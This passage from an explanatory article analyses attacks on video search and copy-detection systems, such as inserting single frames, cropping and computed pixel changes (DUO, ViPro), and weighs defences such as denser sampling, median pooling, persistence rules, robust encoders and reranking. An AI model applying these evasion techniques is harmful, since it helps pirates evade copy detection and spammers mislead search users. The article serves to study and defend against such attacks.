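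It is less clear why frame matching did so poorly. At one frame per second, a five-second clip yields only five frames, of which two or three come from the inserted part. A few chance matches between the host footage and other clips from a similar-looking film could outnumber the matches from those frames. If this explanation is right, frame matching would do better with longer excerpts. Kazempourradi and colleagues cite a 2023 competition in which frame-level descriptors with alignment dominated the search for copied segments.

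Unlike an averaged code, frame matching can also show which seconds someone copied, an advantage that Recall@1 does not measure. SSCD frames recovered the inserted interval with an average overlap of 1.00, where 1 means exact agreement, and DINOv2-S frames with 0.98. Those averages must either exclude the many queries for which another clip ranked first or measure overlap against the correct clip regardless of rank.

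### A first rank is not yet a match

A copy-detection system also needs a threshold for accepting its best match, since most uploads are not copies of anything. The researchers set each threshold so that about 1 per cent of unregistered queries would produce a false match. At that setting, averaged SSCD detected only 54 per cent of all queries, although it had ranked the right clip first for 96 per cent. Clips from the same film have similar averages, so the threshold had to be higher. ISCC Video-256 overtook it, detecting 65 per cent.

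These thresholds are unreliable, however. Between 3.2 and 6.8 per cent of unregistered queries passed on fresh clips, several times the intended rate, because only 20 source clips had been available for setting the thresholds. The drop in score still matters, because an attacker can succeed by lowering the original's score below the threshold, even if the original stays at the top of the list. In the simple model, the insertion lowers the score from 1.0 to 0.58.

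### Single pictures in a copied film

The benchmark did not include pictures scattered through a video, but the same model gives a rough estimate of their effect. Suppose someone copies the one-minute omelette video, the original is in a register, and the software samples one frame per second. If one of the 60 sampled frames shows a car, the average's similarity to the original stays above 0.999. If every second sampled frame shows a car, the similarity falls to 0.77. If all 60 show a car, the similarity is 0.2, and frame matching also fails because no sampled frame comes from the original.

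In the last case, the attacker has to know which frames the software samples, as in the 2017 tests on Google's labels. Copy detection could in principle have the same weakness, since vPDQ and both learned descriptors sampled one frame per second in the benchmark. However, a few pictures inserted at random places are harmless to any of these methods.

Adding pictures instead of replacing frames also delays everything that follows. One extra frame per second makes the video 4 per cent longer. In the benchmark, frame matching with the learned descriptors typically failed once playback was 10 per cent faster, which shifts the end of a five-second clip by nearly half a second. Added pictures would cause the same shift after about 11 seconds. Whether that breaks the match in a long film depends on how much drift the voting step tolerates.

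### Ordinary edits that break a match

Picture-in-picture, which places the registered clip at half size on another clip, defeated every method in the table, although none of the 24 edits was computed to fool a particular fingerprint. People crop videos to fit a phone screen, add borders, record their screens or put a film in the corner of a reaction video, and most aren't thinking about copy detection.

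Smaller changes sometimes prevented a match. For 30 registered clips, Kazempourradi and colleagues searched for the mildest crop that would do so. They started with a crop that kept 90 per cent of the width and height, and this was typically enough to defeat vPDQ, TMK+PDQF, both ISCC codes and DINOv2-S frames. SSCD and averaged DINOv2-S typically held until the crop kept only 80 per cent. The order reversed with faster playback. TMK+PDQF and the longer ISCC code still matched all 30 clips at double speed, because the frames that remain keep their codes.

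A pirate can use the same crop on purpose, and the fingerprint doesn't show whether the crop was deliberate. Accidental edits cause an operator to lose matches at a steady rate, but a pirate can keep trying edits until one works and then use it for every film.

Watermarks did better than fingerprints on these edits. A watermark is a hidden signal that the owner adds to the video before release. The researchers used Video Seal, which hides 256 bits, and counted a success when enough bits matched the expected key (by calculation, roughly two thirds). Video Seal passed this test for 92 per cent of the queries, including those with insertions, compared with 54 to 64 per cent for the four fingerprints. Using a fingerprint alongside the watermark found hardly any more copies. But the test checks for a key that is already known, which is easier than finding the right video in a whole register. A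 watermark also cannot protect films already in circulation without one.

The researchers work for a company that makes provenance software, though the company developed none of the methods they tested. Commercial users have fewer options than the table shows, because SSCD's weights were trained on data licensed only for non-commercial research.

### Attacks computed for video search

Deliberate attacks on search by example are older than ViPro, which Tian and colleagues designed for written queries. In *Targeted Attack for Deep Hashing based Retrieval* (2020), Bai, Chen and colleagues attacked systems that store short binary codes. They altered query images and videos so that the search returned items from a category the attacker chose, while the altered videos looked almost the same as the originals. Zou, Zhao and Ni also addressed the subject in *Adversarial Attack on Video Retrieval*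 (2020).

*DUO* (Yao, Zhan and colleagues, 2023) presents an attack designed to change as little of the video as possible. The attacker, who sees only the result lists, alters one video, aiming to make it bring up the same results as a chosen target video. For example, a video of running might bring up videos of clapping.

She first submits videos and uses the order of the results to train a substitute model, on the principle that a video higher on the list should lie closer to the query. On this substitute she can calculate which frames and pixels have the most influence. DUO looks for a change φ that makes this quantity small:

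distance(features of v + φ, features of the target) + λ‖φ‖²

Here v is the original video, and λ sets how strongly the calculation penalises large changes. The attack limits how many frames and pixel values φ can alter, and how much each value can change. In the main tests, the attacker could alter 4 of 16 frames, by at most 30 steps per value. She then refines these changes on the real system by adjusting the selected values slightly, resubmitting the video, and keeping the adjustment if the result list moves closer to the target's.

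Yao and colleagues tested this on UCF101 and HMDB51, two collections of short clips of human actions. They measured the average overlap between the two result lists, counted from the top. The table gives the figures for one of their two substitute models.

| Model under attack | UCF101, before | UCF101, after | HMDB51, before | HMDB51, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPN | 67.8% | 79.3% | 28.9% | 44.2% |
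| SlowFast | 40.1% | 48.3% | 38.5% | 58.8% |
| I3D | 48.7% | 56.4% | 24.7% | 34.6% |
| Resnet34 | 52.1% | 67.4% | 36.6% | 53.4% |

The overlap rose by 8 to 20 percentage points. These figures are changes in overlap, not success rates. The paper's criterion for success is lenient because any rise counts, so a rival method that raised the overlap for I3D from 48.7 to 49.0 per cent also counts as a success. The starting values are surprisingly high for two videos picked at random, and each figure averages only ten pairs.

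DUO's strength is that it alters very little of the video. On I3D it changed about 2,800 of the 602,112 values in the 16 frames, or 0.5 per cent, while the rival method changed nearly all of them. Choosing the right frames and pixels helped, but less than the method's design might suggest. With randomly chosen pixels, the query step alone raised the overlap on I3D to 52.8 per cent, a gain about half as large as DUO's.

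The attack also needs many queries. The researchers followed it over 5,000 to 15,000, depending on the model and the collection. *QAIR* (2021) reports misleading Bing's image search with 98 per cent success after an average of 33 queries. That attack only had to replace the correct results with any others, which is much easier than bringing up particular videos and is all that a pirate needs.

The 2026 benchmark included a newer test of evasion, in which the attacker had full knowledge of the models. Kazempourradi and colleagues altered every frame of 30 registered clips, changing pixel values by at most 4 steps out of 255. SSCD and DINOv2-S then missed all 30, whether the system averaged the frames or aligned them. vPDQ, TMK+PDQF and both ISCC codes still matched the altered clips, so the changes did not transfer to this older kind of fingerprint. An attacker could evade those by cropping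 the picture instead. No video fingerprint in the benchmark withstood both a small crop and the computed changes.

Computed changes can also create a false match, which could cause an innocent upload to be identified as someone else's film. The benchmark tested this only on single images. Under SSCD, changes of at most 4 steps made 60 per cent of unrelated images the top match for a chosen registered image, and changes of at most 8 steps did so for 97 per cent. With DINOv2-S, the rate at 8 steps was 36 per cent. With PDQ, it was only 6 per cent even at 16 steps, which damaged the images much more.

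## Which defences work, and what do they cost?

An operator can defend against inserted images at every stage, from frame selection to final ranking. Nearly every defence needs more computation or loses some correct results, and an attacker who knows about it can usually adapt.

Researchers have tested few of these defences against unrelated pictures. Hosseini and colleagues tested random sampling indirectly, by inserting pictures at random times, and measured labels rather than search ranks. Gorti and colleagues compared pooling methods on videos with whole other videos spliced in. The evidence for JPEG compression, frame shuffling and specially trained encoders comes from computed pixel changes. None of these studies tried outlier detection, persistence rules, median pooling, a second look by another model or checks against the title, so the figures for those defences are calculations.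 Platforms may have tested them without publishing the results.

### Sampling more frames

Suppose again that the attacker has put a car in the first frame of every second of the one-minute omelette video. A system that takes only those frames gets only images of the car. If it takes more frames at regular intervals, the additional ones show cooking. The table uses the similarities from the earlier example, 0.15 for a cooking frame and 0.30 for a car frame.

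| Frames sampled per second | Frames processed | Share showing the car | Score under mean pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 100% | 0.30 |
| 5 | 300 | 20% | 0.20 |
| 25 | 1,500 | 4% | 0.16 |

Denser sampling removes most of the attacker's gain under mean pooling. But if the system scores a video by its best frame, the omelette video scores 0.30 in all three cases. Denser sampling even helps an attacker who doesn't know the sampling schedule, because a single picture inserted at a random position has a 4 per cent chance of reaching the model at one frame per second and is certain to reach it at 25 frames per second.

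Sampling five frames per second instead of one gives an encoder that handles frames separately five times as much work. Computation rises faster in models that process frames together. At 140 tokens per frame, 300 frames make 42,000 tokens, about nine times the maximum for a video in EmbeddingGemma 2. The part of a transformer that compares every token with every other would need about 88 times as much computation as it does at that maximum. Random sampling reduces the car's average share to the same 4 per cent without adding frames, so it is the better first step for a system that averages.

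The attacker can respond by replacing more frames. If the software samples five regularly spaced frames per second, she can still replace every sampled frame. But she then has to replace 20 per cent of the video instead of 4, and the car flickers five times a second.

### Frames that match neither neighbour

A car picture that lasts for one frame differs from both the frame before it and the frame after it. An ordinary cut produces only one such jump, because the first frame of the new shot resembles the second. Hosseini and colleagues measured these jumps with the histogram difference v(t), which compares frame t with the frame before it. With their threshold, a rule for finding inserted frames could be:

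discard frame t if v(t) > 30,000 and v(t + 1) > 30,000

This rule only requires counting grey values, which takes far less computation than running a neural network, and many systems already do something similar to find cuts. But it has to run on all 1,500 frames before sampling. In the 2017 attack, every sampled frame showed the same car, so a detector given only those 60 frames would find that each one matched its neighbours perfectly.

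The rule would also discard frames lit by a camera flash or strobe light, damaged frames and parts of some animations. This rarely matters for search, because the frames on either side of a flash show the same scene. It matters more if the operator blocks uploads that contain such frames, because many press conference videos include camera flashes.

The simplest way round the rule is to show the car for two frames, so that each matches the other. The operator can extend the rule to longer runs, but then it also discards genuine shots of that length. A histogram also doesn't record where each grey value occurs, so an attacker could adjust the brightness of the car photograph until its histogram resembles that of the kitchen. Comparing embeddings of neighbouring frames would probably catch this, but would take much more computation. The attacker could instead fade the car in and out with the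 same smoothing that hid real cuts from Google's service, but this would keep the picture on screen for longer.

### Compressing or reordering the frames

Other defences process the frames to weaken the attacker's computed changes. JPEG compression discards fine detail, while temporal shuffling reorders the frames in the hope of disrupting those changes more than the real content. Tian and colleagues applied both to videos that an attacker with full knowledge of the model had altered using ViPro. The table shows how often the altered videos then ranked first for the test queries.

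| Defence | Singularity | DRL | Cap4Video |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.81% | 61.24% | 75.20% |
| JPEG compression | 34.85% | 53.57% | 67.76% |
| Temporal shuffling | 38.39% | 39.32% | 55.51% |

Without an attack, the videos ranked first for about 4 to 5 per cent of these queries, so ViPro kept 62 to 90 per cent of its gain. Shuffling worked better than compression on the two models that take 12 frames, but worse on Singularity, which takes four. When the attacker knew only DRL's encoders, the altered videos did better with compression (46.26 per cent) than without it (42.35 per cent).

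Both defences take little computation. Tian and colleagues report results for unaltered videos without a defence but not with one, so their comparison doesn't show how much accuracy ordinary searches would lose. An attacker who expects compression can also account for it in her calculation, as the makers of the hub images did.

Compressing frames or changing their order should do little against an inserted ordinary photograph. A car is still recognisable after compression, and frame order makes no difference if the system encodes frames separately and averages the results. More generally, Zhu, Song and colleagues (2026) found in *Do Input-Level Defenses Transfer to Observation-Level Attacks on VideoLLMs?* that eleven defences that process frames after sampling gave limited and inconsistent protection across five video-language models.

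### Encoders trained against pixel changes

An operator can also train the image encoder to resist small changes. *Robustness in Both Domains* (Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2025) describes two earlier methods for doing this with CLIP. One of them, TeCoA, uses labelled images. It searches for the small change that most weakens the match between an image and the caption for its label, then adjusts the encoder so that the altered image matches again. The resulting encoder performs poorly on classification tasks outside its training data.

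FARE needs no labels. It trains a new encoder to give an altered image the embedding that the old encoder gave the original:

minimise Σ max ‖g_old(x) − g_new(x + δ)‖², with each entry of δ between −ε and ε

Here x is an image, δ is the change to its pixel values, and g_old and g_new are the old and new encoders. The inner step looks for the change that moves the embedding furthest, and the outer step trains the new encoder to undo that movement. Because the new embeddings stay close to the old ones, the operator can keep the existing text encoder. But to clean up an existing collection, the operator has to embed every video in it again.

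Abad Rocamora and colleagues trained and tested their image encoders with pixel values changed by at most 2 on a scale of 0 to 255, while ViPro changed them by up to 16. Training with larger changes might help, but Tian and colleagues warn that this kind of fine-tuning can greatly reduce a model's accuracy.

Abad Rocamora and colleagues extended the idea to the text encoder, so that it tolerates changed characters. This raised accuracy at sorting news texts by topic from 44.5 to 63.3 per cent when one character per text was deliberately changed. However, a FARE model's accuracy at classifying unaltered photographs fell from 74.7 to 65.5 per cent when the team paired it with a text encoder trained on unrestricted character changes. The loss was smaller when they excluded changes that turn one English word into another. A tolerant text encoder could help users who mistype a query, but it has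 no effect on misleading frames.

FARE would not weaken an attack that inserts a photograph of a car, because the attack relies on the encoder recognising the car, and FARE trains the encoder to keep doing so.

### Medians and trimmed means

A trimmed mean drops a fixed number of the highest and lowest scores and averages the rest, while a median takes the middle score. The table compares the two methods for 12 sampled frames, with a trimmed mean that drops the two highest and two lowest scores.

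| Car pictures among 12 frames | Mean pooling | Trimmed mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| 5 | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| 7 | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.30 |

If the car appears in fewer than half of the frames, the median score comes from the frames without it. If it appears in more than half, the video gets the car's full score, which is higher than the score it would get under mean pooling.

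Taking the median does little to stop an attacker who knows the sampling schedule. She can fill all 60 samples with car pictures by replacing 4 per cent of the omelette video, so the median is also a car picture. If the samples are taken at random, she has to replace about half of the video to control the median. The two defences protect far better together than either does alone.

The main drawback of a median is that brief scenes that belong in the video don't affect it either. If two of a travel film's 12 sampled frames show a sports car, the film gets the same 0.15 score as the altered omelette video, which is another example of the trade-off between promotion and suppression.

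Taking the median of the scores also requires a larger index that stores every frame's embedding. To avoid that, the operator can take the median of each entry across the frame embeddings during indexing and store the result as a single vector. With 11 identical cooking frames and one car frame, this vector equals the cooking embedding. Real cooking frames differ, so the car would still shift the vector a little. The method also doesn't work directly on models that process all frames together and output one vector, because they produce no separate frame embeddings. The operator would have to embed short segments separately and take the median across segments.

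### A minimum duration for a match

A persistence rule counts a match only if it lasts for some time. Suppose the software samples five frames per second and scores a video by its best stretch of ten samples, or two seconds, using the lowest score in that stretch:

score = max over t of min(s(t), s(t + 1), …, s(t + 9))

Here s(t) is the similarity between the query and sampled frame t. A car picture in one frame can raise only one of the ten scores. The lowest score is still 0.15, so the omelette video's overall score does not rise.

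Suppose a news programme reviews the year in a montage of one-second shots, one of which shows a harbour fire. For the query "harbour fire", the five samples from that shot score 0.30 and all the others score 0.15. Every stretch of ten samples includes at least five from other shots, so the programme also scores 0.15, even though it shows the fire.

The operator can shorten the required stretch so that the montage passes, but shorter insertions will then pass too. The table lists how long the attacker must display a single picture to be certain of passing each version of the rule.

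| Samples in a row that must match | Length of the inserted picture | Share of a one-minute video | One-second news shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 seconds | 0.3% | Passes |
| 5 | 1 second | 1.7% | Passes |
| 10 | 2 seconds | 3.3% | Fails |
| 25 | 5 seconds | 8.3% | Fails |

Longer insertions are easier for viewers to notice. A viewer may dismiss a single frame as a flicker, but hardly anyone would miss a car that fills the screen for two seconds. The 2017 attack replaces more of the video, 60 frames compared with 50, but it shows each inserted picture for at most 40 milliseconds.

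An attacker can make a long insertion look deliberate, for example by presenting the car as a sponsor's message. The video then shows a car for two seconds, so a search system that returns it for "sports car" has matched the images correctly. The operator has to treat it as spam, under rules about advertising or misleading uploads.

An attacker who knows the sampling schedule doesn't need a long insertion. Ten single frames of the car, spaced a fifth of a second apart, can appear in ten samples in a row while lasting only 0.4 seconds in total. A persistence rule therefore also needs unpredictable sampling, or enough sampled frames to show the cooking between the car pictures.

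Some correct results are so brief that they will fail any fixed rule. The operator could rank short matches lower or send them for a closer check instead of rejecting them.

### Correcting for videos that match too many queries

*Robust Test-Time Video-Text Retrieval* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested a defence on footage with inserted clips. Its MLVP benchmark damages videos in 12 ways, each at five strengths. In one of these, event insertion, software picks a video with similar content from about 3,000 others and splices part of it into the middle of the original. The system then uses the altered video as a query to find its caption in an unaltered collection.

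The defence, HAT-VTR, is a form of test-time adaptation, which means that the system adjusts itself during use, without knowing the correct answers. It addresses hubness, which the researchers found to be worse when queries are damaged. One part adjusts some of the query encoder's parameters after each batch of 16 queries. The other part remembers the scores from about 1,600 recent queries and gives each item a weight:

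weight of item v for query q = exp(100 · s(q, v)) / Σ exp(100 · s(q′, v)), summed over the recent queries q′

Here s(q, v) is the similarity between query q and item v. An item that scores 0.30 for one query and 0.15 for all the others has more than 99.9 per cent of its weight on that query. A hub that scores the same for all 1,600 queries has a 1,600th of its weight on each. The software averages this weight with a second one, which compares the items for a single query, and multiplies the original score by the average.

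The table gives R@1 on MSR-VTT for event insertion. Without damage, the mean-pooling model CLIP4Clip scored 42.5 per cent.

| Insertion ratio | CLIP4Clip | CLIP4Clip with HAT-VTR | X-Pool | X-Pool with HAT-VTR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 37.6% | 40.6% | 40.4% | 42.4% |
| 40% | 34.2% | 39.2% | 37.5% | 40.5% |
| 50% | 30.1% | 35.0% | 35.3% | 39.1% |
| 60% | 27.0% | 31.6% | 33.7% | 37.1% |
| 70% | 22.2% | 26.3% | 30.3% | 35.2% |

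The adaptation recovered about three fifths of CLIP4Clip's loss at the lowest ratio, but only a fifth at the highest. X-Pool also gained 2.9 points on lightly compressed videos, so part of its improvement is unrelated to inserted footage.

The pooling method can matter more than the adaptation. On DiDeMo, another video collection, CLIP4Clip found the right caption for 1.69 per cent of the most heavily altered videos, and adapting it with HAT-VTR raised this to 5.58 per cent. X-Pool, which pools frames differently, reached 29.88 per cent without adaptation.

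HAT-VTR increased the time per query from 2.25 to 32.27 milliseconds, mostly because of encoder updates. The score memory accounted for only 4.2 milliseconds. A variant that combined this memory with an older correction method needed no training. For CLIP4Clip at the highest insertion ratio on MSR-VTT, it scored 25.6 per cent, nearly as much as the full system. A rival method that reduces hubness during training scored slightly higher than both, at 26.5 per cent.

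These experiments differ from an image insertion attack because the inserted footage resembled the original and filled at least 30 per cent of the video, and because the altered video was the query. In text search, the query is text and the altered video is in the index, so HAT-VTR would update the text encoder and leave the video's misleading vector unchanged.

The score memory could still help. Suppose the system scores videos by their best frame, and the recent queries include ten for sports cars and ten for omelettes. The altered omelette video scores 0.30 for all 20, so its weight for each is a twentieth, while a real car video has a weight of a tenth for each car query. The real car video would rank higher. But the advantage almost disappears if few people search for omelettes, and an unaltered video about both subjects would get the same penalty. Zhang and colleagues tested the method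 with written queries, but they damaged only the text, for example with typing errors, and not the videos.

### A second look at the top results

Before showing results, a system can have a video-language model check its best candidates against the query. Li and colleagues' rerankers and RELAY's scene notes already do something similar to improve accuracy.

Whether this catches an inserted picture depends on which frames the second model receives. If it takes 64 evenly spaced frames from the one-minute omelette video, a single car picture has about a 4 per cent chance of being among them, so the model will probably receive only cooking frames and can reject the match. But the same check can reject correct results. In a ten-minute news programme, 64 frames are more than nine seconds apart, so the model would miss the one-second shot of the harbour fire about nine times out of ten.

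To avoid this, the system can record which frame produced the match and give the second model the two seconds around it at the full frame rate. In the news programme, that clip would include about 25 frames of the fire. In the omelette video, it would include one frame of a car among 49 of cooking, which is strong evidence of an insertion. This works only if the index keeps an embedding for each frame, since an average doesn't show which frame matched.

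The second look takes a lot of computation because it runs during the search. Ten candidates with 64 frames each come to 640 frames per query, or about 90,000 tokens at 140 per frame. The operator can reduce this by checking only suspicious results, such as videos whose best frame scores far above their average. That gap is 0.13 in the worked example with one car picture in 12 frames, but it averaged 0.029 in the 24 unaltered videos that Jing and colleagues measured. Long videos with one short relevant scene would also have a large gap, but those are worth checking anyway.

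An attacker could respond with longer insertions, or with computed changes that mislead both models. Misleading both with computed changes would be harder if the second model used a different kind of image encoder, because ViPro's changes carried over mainly between models with the same kind of encoder. The second look doesn't help against suppression, since a video that has dropped off the shortlist never reaches the second model.

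### Title, sound and uploader history

Inserting a picture doesn't change a video's title or speech, so the operator can check whether these match the images. For example, a system could average a score for the frames with a score for the title and transcript. In a search for "sports car", the altered omelette video might score 0.30 for its best frame and 0.10 for its text, for an average of 0.20. A real car video that scored 0.30 on both would average 0.30 and still rank well above it.

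Tian and colleagues suggest adding sound for this reason, though they did not test it. But more sources help only if the system requires them to agree. In a system like CLaMR, which takes the best match for each word from any source, each additional source gives the attacker another place to insert a false match.

Comparing titles takes only one more text embedding per video, while transcribing the speech in every upload takes considerably more computation. The bigger drawback is that these defences drop relevant videos from the results. Many videos have no speech and a title such as "IMG_2041", and people search by image content because titles leave so much out. If a tourist's video of a harbour shows the start of a fire, a newsroom would want to find it, but the title probably won't mention the fire.

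The title is the easiest thing for the attacker to change. She could call her video "Omelettes and sports cars", although viewers can then see the false claim and report it. An uploader's history is harder to fake. If an account has published only cooking videos for years, a sudden match for "sports car" deserves a check. But an attacker can open a new account, which has no history, or buy an old one. If the operator ranks all new accounts lower, honest newcomers also lose visibility, including eyewitnesses uploading their first video.
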